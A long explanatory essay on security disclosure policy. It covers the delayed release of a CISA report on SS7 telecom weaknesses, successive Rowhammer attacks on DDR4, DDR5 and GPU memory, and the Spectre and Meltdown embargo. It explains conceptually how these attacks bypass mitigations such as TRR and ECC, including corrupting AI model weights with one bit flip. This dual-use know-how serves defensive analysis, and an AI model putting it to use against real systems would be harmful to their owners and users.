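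EPIC requested the report in March 2024 under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. Eight months later the government refused to release any of the report's 111 pages. In the refusal letter, which EPIC (2024) quotes in its appeal, the government cited a legal privilege for discussions that precede a government decision. It argued that publication would discourage officials from speaking frankly to one another.

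EPIC replied that outside experts, not officials, had written the report, and that the law required the government to release any factual material it could separate from protected opinions. Wyden, whose staff had read the report, called it a factual technical document that proposed no specific policies for CISA. EPIC now says the report includes recommendations for securing the networks. Both descriptions can be true if the recommendations are technical, but they show that readers could disagree about how far the privilege applied.

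In April 2025 Wyden blocked a quick confirmation of Sean Plankey, the nominee to lead CISA, until the agency agreed to publish the report. EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2025) opened a lawsuit in June. In July the Senate passed a bill requiring publication, and a CISA spokesperson said the agency intended to release the report "with proper clearance", according to Communications Daily's *CISA Plans to Release 2022 Report on US Telecom Vulnerabilities* (2025). In November the report was still secret and the bill was waiting for a House vote, as MeriTalk's *Senators Slam CISA for Hiding ‘Shocking’ Telecom Security Report* noted.

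The lawsuit finally made the report public. EPIC published it on 19 November 2026, with some passages redacted, under the slightly different title "U.S. Telecommunications Security 2022". Reuters quotes the experts as finding "major structural vulnerabilities" and calling the situation "perilous and untenable". They warned that international connections could give attackers "trusted" access, and that few people yet understood how easily someone anywhere in the world could compromise American networks.

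Wyden claims that publishing the report in 2022 would have given Congress "ample time" to set mandatory security standards and prevent Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign linked to China. According to US officials, the hackers targeted nine American telecommunications companies in 2024 and stole call records and recordings. But Wyden himself blames the companies for failing to install security updates and to require more than a password at login. These weaknesses are different from the lack of authentication in SS7, so his claim depends on the report prompting Congress to pass security rules that covered much more than SS7.

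A detailed report from CISA might have carried more weight with Congress than earlier warnings, but that seems unlikely. In their November 2025 letter, Senators Wyden and Warner noted that the Department of Homeland Security had documented the weaknesses in a public report to Congress more than eight years earlier. Congress had not responded with mandatory standards. Even Salt Typhoon had limited effect on regulation. Nextgov/FCW's *Dem lawmakers renew calls for release of delayed telecom security report* (2025) reported that the FCC chairman planned a vote to roll back some of the security provisions introduced after the hack, and the commission approved the change that month.

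### Did publicity or secrecy protect anyone?

Miller and Lange attribute the first SS7 firewalls partly to public reporting of tracking attacks and partly to guidance from the GSMA, the operators' trade association. Those firewalls blocked the SIM attack of February 2025 and many of the queries sent in November 2024. Operators whose customers were targeted had a clear reason to install them.

The networks that let hostile messages into the system had much less reason to act. Their own customers were often not the targets, and some networks earned money by selling access. When the German operator described by Engel complained to the networks where attacks had originated, some did not answer and others "played dumb". Publicity works best when a single company is responsible for the flaw and fears losing customers. Responsibility for SS7 is spread across more than a thousand operators in many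 countries, so 18 years of public demonstrations have led some of them to improve their filters but have not led to a repair.

The claim that withholding information protects users has even less support in this case. Engel had explained the main attacks on stage in 2014, and companies were already selling tracking as a service. CISA said in November 2025 that the report was based on vulnerabilities dating back to the mid-1990s. Keeping it secret could not hide the general method from attackers, but it denied Congress and the public a recent assessment that the government had paid for. Whatever the merits of telling governments first, the US government had this report for four years, and phone users saw no repair as a result.

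Some details may still have deserved protection. For example, a list of the defences missing from a particular American network could help an attacker choose where to start. The government could have published a version without such details in 2022, much like the redacted one it eventually released. The refusal letter contained no argument that publication would help attackers, so CISA's decision is also a poor example of secrecy for security reasons.

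### What users and banks can do without a repair

Publishing a flaw can still help if it persuades people to stop relying on the flawed system for important tasks. A bank can replace text-message codes with approval in its own app, a small code-generating device or a physical security key. An attacker who redirects a customer's texts then receives no codes from the bank. The bank can do this without waiting for any telephone operator, and the change protects customers even when they roam on a badly defended network.

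Official advice gradually moved in this direction. In 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology classed login codes sent by phone as a "restricted" method in its rules for federal agencies. Agencies that used them had to warn people of the risks and offer an alternative. In December 2024, after Salt Typhoon, CISA advised people in senior government and political positions to stop using text-message codes and to communicate through apps with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read messages. The government had refused to release the telecommunications report a month earlier. The advice was useful without the report, but publishing both would have made it easier to see why the advice mattered.

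Text codes still protect an account better than a password alone, so people should replace them with a stronger method, not just turn them off. They also need to check how the account handles a forgotten password, because if the service resets it by text, an attacker who can redirect texts may still get in. Some services offer no alternative to texts, and then only the service can remove the risk.

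Encrypted apps protect the content of calls and messages, but not the phone's location. The network has to know which tower is nearest to deliver a call, and SS7 and Diameter can reveal that information whichever apps the owner uses. Avoiding this kind of tracking requires disconnecting the phone from the mobile network and giving up ordinary calls and texts.

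## Rowhammer: open publication and a series of broken mitigations

Rowhammer is a flaw that has affected memory chips from all the major makers. A program that repeatedly opens one row of memory cells can change the data in neighbouring rows, even if that data belongs to another program. A bank that distrusts SS7 can send its login codes another way, but a computer cannot work without memory. Researchers published the flaw in 2014. Chip makers have since added several mitigations, and researchers have repeatedly published ways round them.

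### How one row disturbs another

Almost every computer uses dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) as its main memory. DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The cells sit in rows, and the computer has to open a whole row to read or write anything in it. Because the charge leaks away, the computer also refreshes every row, every 64 milliseconds in DDR4 memory and every 32 in the newer DDR5.

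Opening a row makes the cells in the rows next to it leak charge slightly faster. This does no harm in ordinary use, but if a program opens a row many thousands of times before the next refresh, a nearby cell can lose enough charge to flip its bit. For his doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich, *System-level Evaluation of Advanced Rowhammer Attacks on Deployed Mitigations*, Jattke (2025) tested 128 rows on each of two DDR5 modules. Bits in the weakest rows flipped after the rows on either side had each been opened about 16,000 times.

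One flipped bit can be serious because some bits control access to memory. An operating system keeps tables that record which parts of memory each program may use. An attacker who changes the right entry can read and write the rest of memory and take over the machine.

Manufacturers increase memory capacity by packing smaller cells closer together, which tends to make them easier to disturb. The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) cites 2020 research in which bits flipped after fewer row openings in newer chips. The trend has not been steady, though, since Jattke found DDR5 cells about as vulnerable as DDR4 cells.

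The spacing of a memory chip's cells and any protective circuitry inside it are fixed once the chip leaves the factory. Updating a computer's firmware, the built-in software that starts it, can change how the computer handles its memory but not the memory itself. Replacing a memory module helps only if a less vulnerable one is on sale.

### Refreshing, correcting and counting

The simplest mitigation is to refresh the memory more often, which gives an attacker less time between refreshes. An attacker can open a DDR5 row about once every 50 nanoseconds, or roughly 640,000 times in the usual 32 milliseconds between refreshes. In Jattke's test, the weakest rows had bit flips after about 32,000 openings of their two neighbours combined. Preventing flips by faster refreshing alone would take about 20 times as many refreshes, leaving little or no time for ordinary work because programs cannot use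 memory while it refreshes.

Error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra check bits alongside the data. The usual version can repair one wrong bit in a group and detect two. Three wrong bits may look like a single error somewhere else, in which case the computer changes a bit that was correct. Engineers designed ECC for chance faults, such as those from cosmic rays. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* warns that current versions therefore can't reliably detect errors an attacker produces.

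Target row refresh (TRR) is meant to find the row under attack. The memory chip, or in some computers the processor, counts how often certain rows open and refreshes their neighbours early if a count gets too high. One section of a DDR5 chip can have 65,536 rows, and TRR has counters for only a few of them, so it has to sample which rows to track. An attacker who works out how it samples can avoid detection.

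### Testing the mitigations in public

Yoongu Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel published the first broad study of Rowhammer at an academic conference in June 2014. Until then, engineers had treated such memory disturbances mainly as a reliability problem. In March 2015 Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien, writing for Google's Project Zero, showed how to turn a flipped bit into full control of a Linux laptop. Dullien, under the name Halvar Flake, had guessed Kaminsky's DNS method in 2008.

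Memory makers then built TRR into DDR4 chips and presented it as the solution, without publishing how it worked. In March 2020 a team from Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, ETH Zurich and the chip company Qualcomm released TRRespass, which got past TRR by attacking several rows at once. In November 2021 Jattke and others released Blacksmith, a program that automatically tried a much wider range of access patterns. In 2024 Jattke's group published ZenHammer, which extended the attacks to computers with recent AMD processors and produced the first reported bit flips on DDR5.

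| Study | Tested | Main protection | Showed flipped bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 2014 | 129 DDR3 modules | ordinary refresh | 110 |
| Project Zero, 2015 | 29 laptops | ordinary refresh | 15 |
| TRRespass, 2020 | 42 DDR4 modules | TRR | 13 |
| Blacksmith, 2021 | 40 DDR4 modules | TRR | 40 |
| ZenHammer, 2024 | 10 DDR5 modules | improved TRR | 1 |

These figures depend on how effective the attack is as well as on the quality of the memory. The DDR4 figure tripled between 2020 and 2021 because Blacksmith found weaknesses that TRRespass had missed, not because the memory got worse. A module that passed the 2020 test was therefore not necessarily safe. The same caution applies to the single DDR5 module in the last row.

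The industry already knew about the flaw, so from 2020 onwards these researchers were reporting that a mitigation had failed. The response to ZenHammer shows how this changes disclosure. AMD received the research on 26 February 2024 and published a notice 28 days later, when the embargo ended. According to the notice, the researchers "do not consider these rowhammering attacks to be a new issue". AMD had no fix to offer. It referred customers to their memory or computer maker and repeated its existing advice, which included using ECC and refreshing memory more often.

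### Phoenix

DDR5 did not look safe for long. *Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 DDR5 modules from SK Hynix, the largest DRAM maker, and flipped bits on all of them. The modules dated from late 2021 to late 2024, and ZenHammer had not flipped a bit on any of them.

The team, from ETH Zurich and Google, first used special test boards to find out when the chips' TRR did and did not count row openings. DDR5 had far fewer gaps in this counting than DDR4, and an attack had to stay in step with thousands of refreshes to use them. Earlier attacks fell out of step, but Phoenix could detect a missed refresh and correct its timing.

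The researchers then took full control of a desktop computer with standard settings, starting from an ordinary user account. The headline figure of 109 seconds comes from the fastest of ten successful runs on one memory module. Jattke reports an average of 5 minutes 19 seconds and a slowest time of just over 17 minutes, which would still be quick enough for most attackers.

He also used the flips found on all 15 modules to simulate other attacks. On 11 of them, an attacker could have broken into the system of another customer on the same physical server by corrupting that customer's cryptographic key. On five, an attacker could have altered the program that grants administrator rights on Linux.

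Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* notes that the team tested only one AMD platform and memory from one maker. Some Intel processors add their own mitigation, and Jattke knew of no attack that had defeated both that and the memory's TRR at once. The team did not test other makers' memory because of the work involved, which Jattke estimated at two person-years for Phoenix. SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5* reports that the researchers warned against assuming other makers' modules are safe.

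The team reported the flaw to SK Hynix, processor vendors and major cloud companies in early June 2025. The Swiss national cybersecurity centre reserved an entry for it in the international CVE catalogue on 17 June and published the entry on 15 September, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-6202* (2025). AMD had released firmware updates for desktop and laptop computers the week before.

The researchers also recommended tripling the refresh rate, which stopped Phoenix on their test systems but reduced performance by 8.4 per cent. By the arithmetic above, tripling still leaves time for more than 200,000 openings, many more than are needed to flip bits in the weakest rows. It probably worked because Phoenix had to spend much of the available time waiting to avoid TRR. An attack that used the time more efficiently might succeed even at the higher rate, so tripling is a reasonable stopgap but can't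 be relied on for the life of the module. The researchers expect the affected chips to "remain vulnerable for many years".

### Graphics cards and NVIDIA's advice

Graphics processors (GPUs), which many companies now use to run AI models, have their own memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025), from the University of Toronto, reported the first Rowhammer flips in this memory. The team produced eight flips on one NVIDIA A6000 workstation card. An NVIDIA RTX 3080 and an A100 showed none, but the sample was small because GPU memory is soldered and the cards are expensive.

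Even one flip could ruin an AI model that shared the card with the attacker's program. A model stores what it has learned as numbers, often in a 16-bit format. Flipping the most significant bit of a number's exponent can turn 0.5 into 32,768. Lin and colleagues flipped one such bit in each of five image-recognition models, and every model's accuracy fell below 1 per cent, from about 80 per cent in some cases.

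The researchers reported the problem to NVIDIA on 15 January 2025 and also warned major cloud companies. NVIDIA confirmed it and issued a public notice in July. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reports that the notice advised customers to turn on ECC as a precaution. On the A6000, ECC could slow AI work by up to 10 per cent and took up 6.25 per cent of the memory. AMD's *GPUHammer*, a notice about its own graphics cards, assured customers that ECC would either fix or report the corruption.

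The advice was sensible at the time because every flip Lin and colleagues had seen was a single-bit error, which ECC can correct. But they warned that future attacks might flip several bits together and get past the ECC built into newer GPUs. An earlier attack, ECCploit, had already done this to ordinary server memory.

About a year later, the same laboratory broke error correction (ECC) on graphics cards. *GPUThor* (2026) reports 500 to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier GPU attacks. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, an ordinary program took full control of the host computer with ECC on, using any of four NVIDIA workstation cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. NVIDIA published a security notice on 21 August 2026, four days before the paper appeared.

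CyberInsider reports that ECC detected 387 double errors that it could not repair and wrongly "repaired" two triple errors, which silently corrupted the data. Detection did not always help, because an attacking program could briefly use the corrupted data before the system shut the program down. On an A6000, uncorrectable errors forced a reset about once every two hours. Repeated errors can use up the card's spare rows, after which the card flags itself for replacement.

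Owners should still turn ECC on, since it corrects single errors and detects many larger ones. But an owner who had followed the 2025 advice and accepted the slowdown might reasonably have thought the problem was solved. A vendor can make this misunderstanding less likely by stating which attacks a mitigation has stopped in tests and which it has not been tested against. For GPUHammer, it would have been enough to state that ECC had stopped only single-bit errors.

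### Should researchers release the attack code?

Lin and colleagues put their code online for other researchers, and the Phoenix team promised to do the same. There is a good case for publishing it, because memory makers had presented TRR as a solution when it was not, and outsiders could show this only by running attacks. Public code also lets cloud companies test their own modules and other researchers check the results.

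Publishing attack code does more harm when a patch cannot remove the flaw. Code for Phoenix will keep working against the same memory modules for years unless their owners change how the computer refreshes them, and it gives an attacker the results of two person-years of work. An attacker still needs to run a program on the target machine and match the attack to its hardware. Rowhammer is therefore a poor choice for most criminals, who have easier methods, but it is a greater concern on cloud servers, where strangers routinely run programs on the same machine.

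A compromise would be to release the code that tests for flips and withhold the code that takes over the machine. This would mainly stop people who lacked the skill to combine the test code with a published exploit. For Phoenix, producing the flips was the hard part, and the takeover relied on Rubicon, which Jattke, Razavi and two colleagues had already published.

### Secret mitigations and an open standard

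The makers' secrecy about TRR makes the first attack slower to develop, but it doesn't make later ones much harder. DDR5 had been on the market for about four years before Phoenix, and uncovering the details of its improved TRR took months of specialist work. Once the team had studied two modules, though, the resulting attacks worked on all 15. Jattke expects the next version from the same maker to take less time.

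Keeping TRR designs secret also leaves honest buyers knowing less than a determined attacker. Buyers cannot compare one maker's TRR with another's, and reviewers cannot look for mistakes before the chips go on sale. A sound mitigation should still work after its design becomes public, but anyone who learns how TRR works can design an access pattern to get past it. Google attributes TRR's failures partly to this predictability.

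Per-row activation counting (PRAC) is an attempt to build one. The memory counts how often every row is opened, rather than sampling a few rows, and alerts the rest of the system when a row is opened too often. The system then gives the memory time to refresh the neighbouring rows. Google helped develop PRAC through JEDEC, the memory standards body, which added it to the DDR5 standard in April 2024. The cells still disturb one another, so PRAC is a mitigation by the definition used here. If it works as intended, though, an attacker could never open a row often enough to flip a bit. Marazzi and colleagues consider such counters "mandatory" for future devices.

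PRAC is not yet proven. Each maker must set the alarm below the number of openings that would flip the weakest cell, and may have to lower it as cells shrink. The memory and the processor must also both support the feature. The same is true of refresh management, an earlier addition to DDR5 that lets a processor give the memory extra time for protective refreshes. AMD's ZenHammer notice recommended processors that support it. Most DDR5 modules that Jattke examined advertised refresh management, but none of the three Intel and AMD processors he tested used it. The public standard at least made it possible to find that gap. Buyers of PRAC memory will need similar tests on finished computers.

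### What an embargo can achieve in three months

None of the embargoes was long enough for anyone to replace the affected chips. ZenHammer's lasted four weeks, Phoenix's just over three months and GPUHammer's about six months. PRAC entered the DDR5 standard almost ten years after Kim's paper, but DDR5 systems still lacked it when Google wrote about Phoenix in September 2025.

A short embargo can still help if someone has a mitigation to prepare. AMD used the Phoenix embargo to finish its firmware updates. Cloud companies could test a higher refresh rate and decide whether to accept the slowdown. They had the most to gain because they rent parts of the same machine to different customers. GPUHammer's six-month embargo is harder to justify. NVIDIA needed time to confirm the result, but its main advice was to turn on a feature that the cards already had. Cloud companies that knew in January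 could turn it on immediately, while other owners had to wait until July for the advice.

Long embargoes are also hard to maintain when several teams work on the same hardware. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) lists two further attacks on graphics memory from one conference that year, GPUBreach by Lin's group and GDDRHammer by another. Independent teams were evidently looking for similar weaknesses, and less public groups may have been too.

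An embargo on Phoenix until PRAC memory was widely available would have lasted for years. Meanwhile, SK Hynix's customers would have kept buying the affected modules without knowing they should refresh them more often or ask for better ones.

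## Spectre and Meltdown: a seven-month embargo on a flaw built into processors

Spectre and Meltdown let one program read another's data, including passwords and encryption keys, whereas Rowhammer lets it corrupt that data. Jann Horn, a 22-year-old researcher on Google's Project Zero, discovered the flaws in April 2017, according to the Taipei Times (2018). The companies involved kept them secret until 3 January 2018 and used the time to prepare mitigations for most large systems. Some of those mitigations caused serious faults, and researchers have kept finding related flaws since.

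### How a discarded guess leaves a trace

A processor may wait several hundred clock cycles, its basic steps, for a value to arrive from main memory. To avoid some of these waits, it keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast store on the chip. It also works ahead while it waits, which is called speculative execution.

Suppose a program receives a request for item 900 on a list. It must first check that the list is that long, but the list's length has to come from main memory. Earlier requests have passed this check, so the processor guesses that this one will too, saves its current state and fetches the item. If the guess is right, the processor has already done useful work. If the list has only 100 items, the processor returns to the saved state and discards what it did. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) explains that engineers had assumed such mistakes did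 not affect security, since the program never receives the discarded results.

The cache, however, keeps whatever the processor fetched during the wrong guess. A program can detect this because data in the cache loads faster than data in main memory. This is a side channel, a way to learn information from a by-product of a computation, such as its timing or power use.

*Meltdown*, by Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, demonstrates the effect with 256 pages of memory, none of which is in the cache at the start. Working ahead, the processor uses the number 84 to choose a page and loads page 84 into the cache. It then finds that the program should never have reached this step and discards the result. Afterwards the program times how long each page takes to load. Page 84 is fast and the other 255 are slow, so the number must have been 84. The researchers supplied the number in this demonstration,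 but in an attack it would be one byte of secret data, which has 256 possible values. The attacker would then move on to the next byte.

Lipp and colleagues used Meltdown to read memory at 3.2 to 503 kilobytes a second, depending on the computer. At the highest speed, copying a gigabyte takes about 33 minutes, and at the lowest more than three and a half days. Horn (2018) reported that his Spectre programs were slower, reading 1,500 to 2,000 bytes a second. At that speed, an attacker who has found a 32-byte encryption key can still copy it almost instantly.

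As with Rowhammer, the attacker must first run a program on the target machine, which is easiest on a shared cloud server. Web pages also run programs written in JavaScript, and Kocher and colleagues used one to read data from the browser running it.

### What operating systems could block

The kernel, the core of an operating system, can access all of a computer's memory. Before 2018, operating systems listed the kernel's memory in every program's memory map and marked it off limits. This saved time because the processor did not have to switch maps whenever a program needed the kernel to do something, such as write a file.

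Meltdown bypassed the mark that protected kernel memory. On Intel processors made since 2010, a program that tried to read this memory would receive an error, but the processor could briefly work with the forbidden data before the error took effect, long enough to leave a trace in the cache. Horn suggested that Intel chose this design because making every read wait for the permission check could slow the processor considerably.

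Operating systems could largely block Meltdown by removing the kernel's memory from each program's memory map. Researchers at Graz University of Technology in Austria had already designed such a change, called KAISER, to stop programs from working out where the kernel was in memory, knowledge that helps attackers exploit other bugs. Lipp and colleagues, several of whom had worked on KAISER, describe its protection against Meltdown as "inadvertent". KAISER leaves an attacker very little to read, but it is only a mitigation because the processor still checks permission too late. A complete fix requires a new processor that blocks the data before doing any work with it.

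Spectre is harder to block because it makes the victim's program read its own data. The attacker first sends the program requests for items within a list. These pass the program's bounds check, which trains the processor to predict that the next request will pass too. The attacker then sends a request that should fail. Acting on the wrong prediction, the processor fetches data from beyond the end of the list and leaves a trace of it. KAISER does not help because the victim's program has permission to read all of that data.

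In another form of Spectre, the attacker makes the processor guess wrongly which part of a program to run next. Google's *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018) warned that no single fix covered Meltdown and both forms of Spectre. For the first form of Spectre, programmers could insert instructions that made the processor wait at risky checks, but they had to find those checks in each program. For the second, they could rebuild software with a technique called retpoline, which steers the processor away from the dangerous guess. Chip makers could also update the processor's microcode, the low-level instructions inside it.

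Kocher and colleagues called such countermeasures "makeshift". They argued that a sound solution needed new processor designs and agreed rules about what information a processor may leak while working ahead. Their attacks worked on Intel and AMD processors and on Arm-based chips from Samsung and Qualcomm, so a customer could not avoid Spectre by choosing a different maker.

In a statement that Horn published with his findings, Intel denied that the attacks meant a processor was "working outside its intended functional specification". Arm likewise described speculation as "working as intended". Both were right about the engineering, since the designers had chosen to let processors work this way. But the behaviour was still a security flaw, because customers had never intended to let other people's programs read their passwords.

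### From 1 June to 3 January

Horn reported the two forms of Spectre to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Although the Taipei Times dates his discovery of both Spectre and Meltdown to April, his first report did not mention Meltdown. His team had discussed reading kernel memory directly but thought it unlikely to work. They later tested it and reported Meltdown before 28 July, when the security researcher Anders Fogh published an account of his own unsuccessful attempt. Vendors therefore knew about Spectre for 216 days before the flaws were made public, and about Meltdown for at least 159 days.

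Project Zero's usual 90-day limit would have ended on 30 August. Global News' *Intel hid security flaws from U.S. officials until they were leaked* reports that AMD told Congress Project Zero had extended it twice, first to 3 January and then to 9 January. According to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*, the companies attributed the extra time to the "complex nature" of the flaw and its mitigations.

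Part of the delay had more to do with organisation. At a conference in August 2018, staff from Google, Microsoft and Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, said the companies had at first worked separately. After a few months they realised they had to work together, SC Magazine reports, but lawyers first had to agree on how to protect trade secrets. They met in November 2017, more than two months after the original deadline. Eric Doerr of Microsoft recalled that they made progress once people shared ideas, although the technical problems were no easier. An earlier meeting might have shortened the embargo.

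On 2 January 2018 the technology website The Register reported that a serious flaw in Intel processors was behind recent changes to Linux and Windows. Google and the other companies then published on 3 January, six days earlier than planned. By chance, this was the date Project Zero had set in its first extension.

### Reading the flaw from public changes to Linux

Anyone can read the Linux kernel's code, and its developers discuss most changes on public mailing lists, so they could not prepare a change as large as KAISER in secret, the way the DNS vendors had prepared their patches in 2008. Manion dates the first public signs of Meltdown and Spectre to November 2017.

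KAISER gave the developers a cover story, much as random ports had for DNS. They could present it as protection for the kernel's location in memory, which was its original purpose. But the change noticeably slowed computers down, and developers would not normally have hurried to accept that for such a modest benefit. Michael Schwarz of the Graz team noticed that they had also left parts of the work unexplained. "We wondered why these people were investing so much time," he said in an interview carried by the Taipei Times. He and his colleagues concluded that the companies were secretly defending against a much more serious attack.

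The Register's *'Kernel memory leaking' Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* (2018) collected the public clues. Someone had removed explanatory comments from the Linux code. Microsoft had added changes similar to those in Linux to test versions of Windows in November and December. Microsoft also planned to restart machines in its cloud service on 10 January, and Amazon had warned its cloud customers about a major security update. A software developer blogging as Python Sweetness had already inferred that an embargo covered a flaw in Intel processors and that only new hardware would fully fix it.

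An AMD engineer gave the most revealing clue when he told the Linux developers over Christmas that AMD processors did not need the change because they did not allow "speculative references" to protected kernel data. AMD had a good reason to say this, since the change would otherwise have slowed its customers' computers to protect against a flaw their processors did not have. But the message pointed outsiders to speculative execution. The Register recalled Fogh's July article and correctly guessed that Intel processors could work with kernel data before checking permission.

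The Register had worked out Meltdown but did not describe Spectre. Google published both the next day, explaining that public reports and growing speculation had increased the risk of an attack. It could have held back the Spectre details until 9 January, but this would probably have achieved little. Researchers everywhere now knew to look at speculative execution, and the main Spectre mitigations for Linux needed more than six days of work.

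### Why several teams found Meltdown

Schwarz and two colleagues in Graz independently found Meltdown and reported it to Intel. Intel replied a week later that they were the fourth team to report this kind of attack within a few months, according to a Wired article quoted by Gruber (2018). Werner Haas and Thomas Prescher of Cyberus Technology, a German security company, had also found Meltdown. Paul Kocher, who found Spectre independently of Horn, called the overlap "a crazy coincidence".

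Fogh gave a more convincing explanation in cyber.wtf's *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (2018). He compared research on processors to mapping unknown territory. Researchers all begin with the same published papers, so they see the same gaps and tend to explore them in the same order. Papers on cache side channels from around 2005 had laid the groundwork for Meltdown. Manion traces discussion of the underlying problem back to 1995.

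The mitigation probably also helped the Graz team. They had designed KAISER, so they knew its official purpose hardly seemed to justify the hurry. The four reports therefore do not show how often researchers would have rediscovered the flaws if the companies had left no public clues. But attackers could read the same Linux messages, and by December they had nearly as much to work from as the Graz team. Manion thought a long embargo was unlikely to hold in a case of this size.

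Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaws before January. Intel (2018) wrote to members of Congress that it had seen no indication of this when it assessed the flaws, but that is weak evidence because the attacks leave few traces. Kim (2018), testifying for Arm, acknowledged that the company could not detect whether anyone had exploited the flaws. She added that researchers had seen a rise in malicious programs using them only after publication. Widespread criminal use in 2017 is therefore unlikely, but a careful spy could have used them unnoticed.

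### What the time achieved

Cloud companies had the most urgent need for mitigations. In one of Horn's tests, someone with full control of a virtual machine, a simulated computer like those cloud companies rent out, could read the memory of the physical machine it ran on. Preparing the attack took 10 to 30 minutes on a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory. Google warned that an attacker could read the data of other customers on the same machine this way.

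By the time the flaws were made public, users of Gmail and most other Google services didn't need to do anything, though customers of Google's main cloud computing service still had to take some steps. Fortune (2018) reported that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were updating their data centres that week, in some cases earlier than planned. Windows, Linux and Apple's macOS had all adopted versions of KAISER.

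If the flaws had been published in June 2017, these companies would have had none of this work done. Intel argued in its letter that the embargo had reduced the risk of attacks before mitigations were ready. The argument is sound for Meltdown, because KAISER was still a research design in June and operating systems could not have safely adopted it immediately. The embargo helped less with Spectre, because many programs still had no protection in January.

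Smaller organisations also lost time because the flaws were published early, and Red Hat had to rush out its updates. But Christopher Robinson, who managed Red Hat's security programme, rated the flaws "important" rather than "critical" and considered some of the ordinary bugs Red Hat patched each year much more dangerous.

### Updates that caused new faults

In its letter of 31 January, Intel claimed that the industry had "effective mitigations" ready by early January. Nine days earlier, Intel had told customers to stop installing some of its new microcode because it was making computers restart unexpectedly. The microcode was part of the protection against Spectre, so owners had to choose between an unstable machine and a less protected one until Intel fixed the microcode.

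Some computers with AMD processors would not start after a Windows update. Microsoft suspended the update for those machines and blamed AMD chips that did not match the documentation it had received. Manion lists other problems, including Dell machines that behaved unpredictably and Lenovo computers that stopped working under one version of Linux. Global News reports that Microsoft had warned several antivirus makers a few weeks in advance so that they could avoid conflicts, but some antivirus programs still stopped working.

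The most serious mistake was in Microsoft's Meltdown update for 64-bit versions of Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 R2. It gave ordinary programs access to the memory tables that Rowhammer attackers try to corrupt, so any program could read the kernel's memory and take complete control of the computer. Meltdown itself only let an attacker read memory, and much more slowly, so until the mistake was fixed, people who had installed the update were in more danger than people who hadn't. The Swedish researcher Ulf Frisk made the mistake public in March 2018, and Microsoft corrected it that month.

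Manion attributes the faulty updates to the complexity of processors and operating systems and, in some cases, to too little preparation time. The early publication can explain only part of the problem. The Windows 7 mistake went unnoticed for almost three months after release, so six more days of private testing would probably not have exposed it. The embargo may also have contributed by limiting the number of testers, as secrecy did with the DNS patch in 2008.

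The successful updates also slowed computers down. Before publication, The Register estimated a slowdown of 5 to 30 per cent, depending on the task and the processor, and cited a database test that ran 17 to 23 per cent slower. According to Fortune, Intel maintained that the average user would notice little difference. Both could be right, because KAISER adds work each time a program calls on the kernel, which a busy database does constantly and a word processor much less often. Some newer Intel processors had a feature that reduced the slowdown.

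A hospital or factory might be at greater risk from a faulty update than from an attack, since few strangers run programs on its control systems. Manion advised such organisations to test the updates thoroughly before installing them. Cloud companies had much less choice because their business was running strangers' programs.

### Processors sold before buyers knew

Intel launched its eighth-generation Core desktop processors, which had both flaws, in October 2017, four months after Horn's report. Computer makers kept selling machines with affected processors through the Christmas season, and buyers could not have known that an update would soon slow some of those machines. American customers filed class actions against Intel within weeks of the flaws' publication.

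Their complaint has some merit. Project Zero set the date, but it consulted the companies developing the mitigations. Those companies were still selling processors, so an embargo meant to protect users also protected the companies' sales. In its letter, Intel answered nine questions about the embargo from members of a House committee, but none of the questions concerned people who bought processors during it.

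The vendors could not have warned buyers without also alerting attackers. Even a vague announcement that recent Intel processors had a flaw in their handling of kernel memory would have given researchers a strong lead, as The Register showed by working from hints. Buyers also had few alternatives. They could have avoided Meltdown by choosing AMD, but Spectre affected all the main makers, and the vendors could not realistically have stopped selling processors for seven months.

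Compensating buyers afterwards would have been fairer. Intel could have offered refunds or discounts to people who had bought a processor after 1 June and lost a lot of speed. This would have kept the flaw secret while removing some of the financial benefit of a long embargo. Somebody buying a single laptop cannot negotiate such terms the way a large cloud company can in its contracts.

In October 2018 Intel began selling desktop processors with hardware protection against Meltdown, though they still relied on software and microcode to protect against Spectre. Flawed processors stayed on sale after publication, but buyers could now take the flaws into account.

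### A series of disclosures

By July 2018, researchers had published three more flaws of the same kind, and Manion expected others. Each new flaw tested the mitigations for earlier ones, much as TRRespass and Phoenix tested successive protections against Rowhammer.

Intel and several research teams published a group of flaws called microarchitectural data sampling (MDS) in May 2019. These let a program pick up data passing through small temporary stores inside an Intel processor. KAISER, which removes the kernel's memory from the program's map, did not stop this because the data leaked from inside the processor. According to a Wired article quoted in *Meltdown Redux* (pbokelly, 2019), Intel had asked two groups working independently to keep their findings secret, some for more than a year. The researchers accused Intel of playing down the danger and warned that owners might have to disable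 some processor features as well as install the update.

One MDS attack, Fallout, worked better on the processors with built-in Meltdown protection than on older ones, because Intel's repair of the fault behind Meltdown had made a related leak worse. A promise that new hardware will solve the problem therefore needs as much scrutiny as a software mitigation.

In July 2022 researchers at ETH Zurich published Retbleed, an attack that bypassed retpoline on some Intel and AMD processors. Retpoline had replaced a risky kind of jump in programs with one that engineers considered safer. Retbleed showed that attackers could also make the processor mispredict where the replacement jump would go.

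Downfall had a longer embargo than Spectre. Daniel Moghimi reported it to Intel on 24 August 2022 and published it 349 days later, on 8 August 2023. It exploited an instruction that speeds up collecting data scattered around memory, and it affected Intel processors from the sixth to the eleventh generation. Intel's microcode update could slow some programs that used the instruction heavily by up to 50 per cent. Several of these generations went on sale after Spectre and Meltdown became public in January 2018, so Intel had not found every similar leak before selling new designs.

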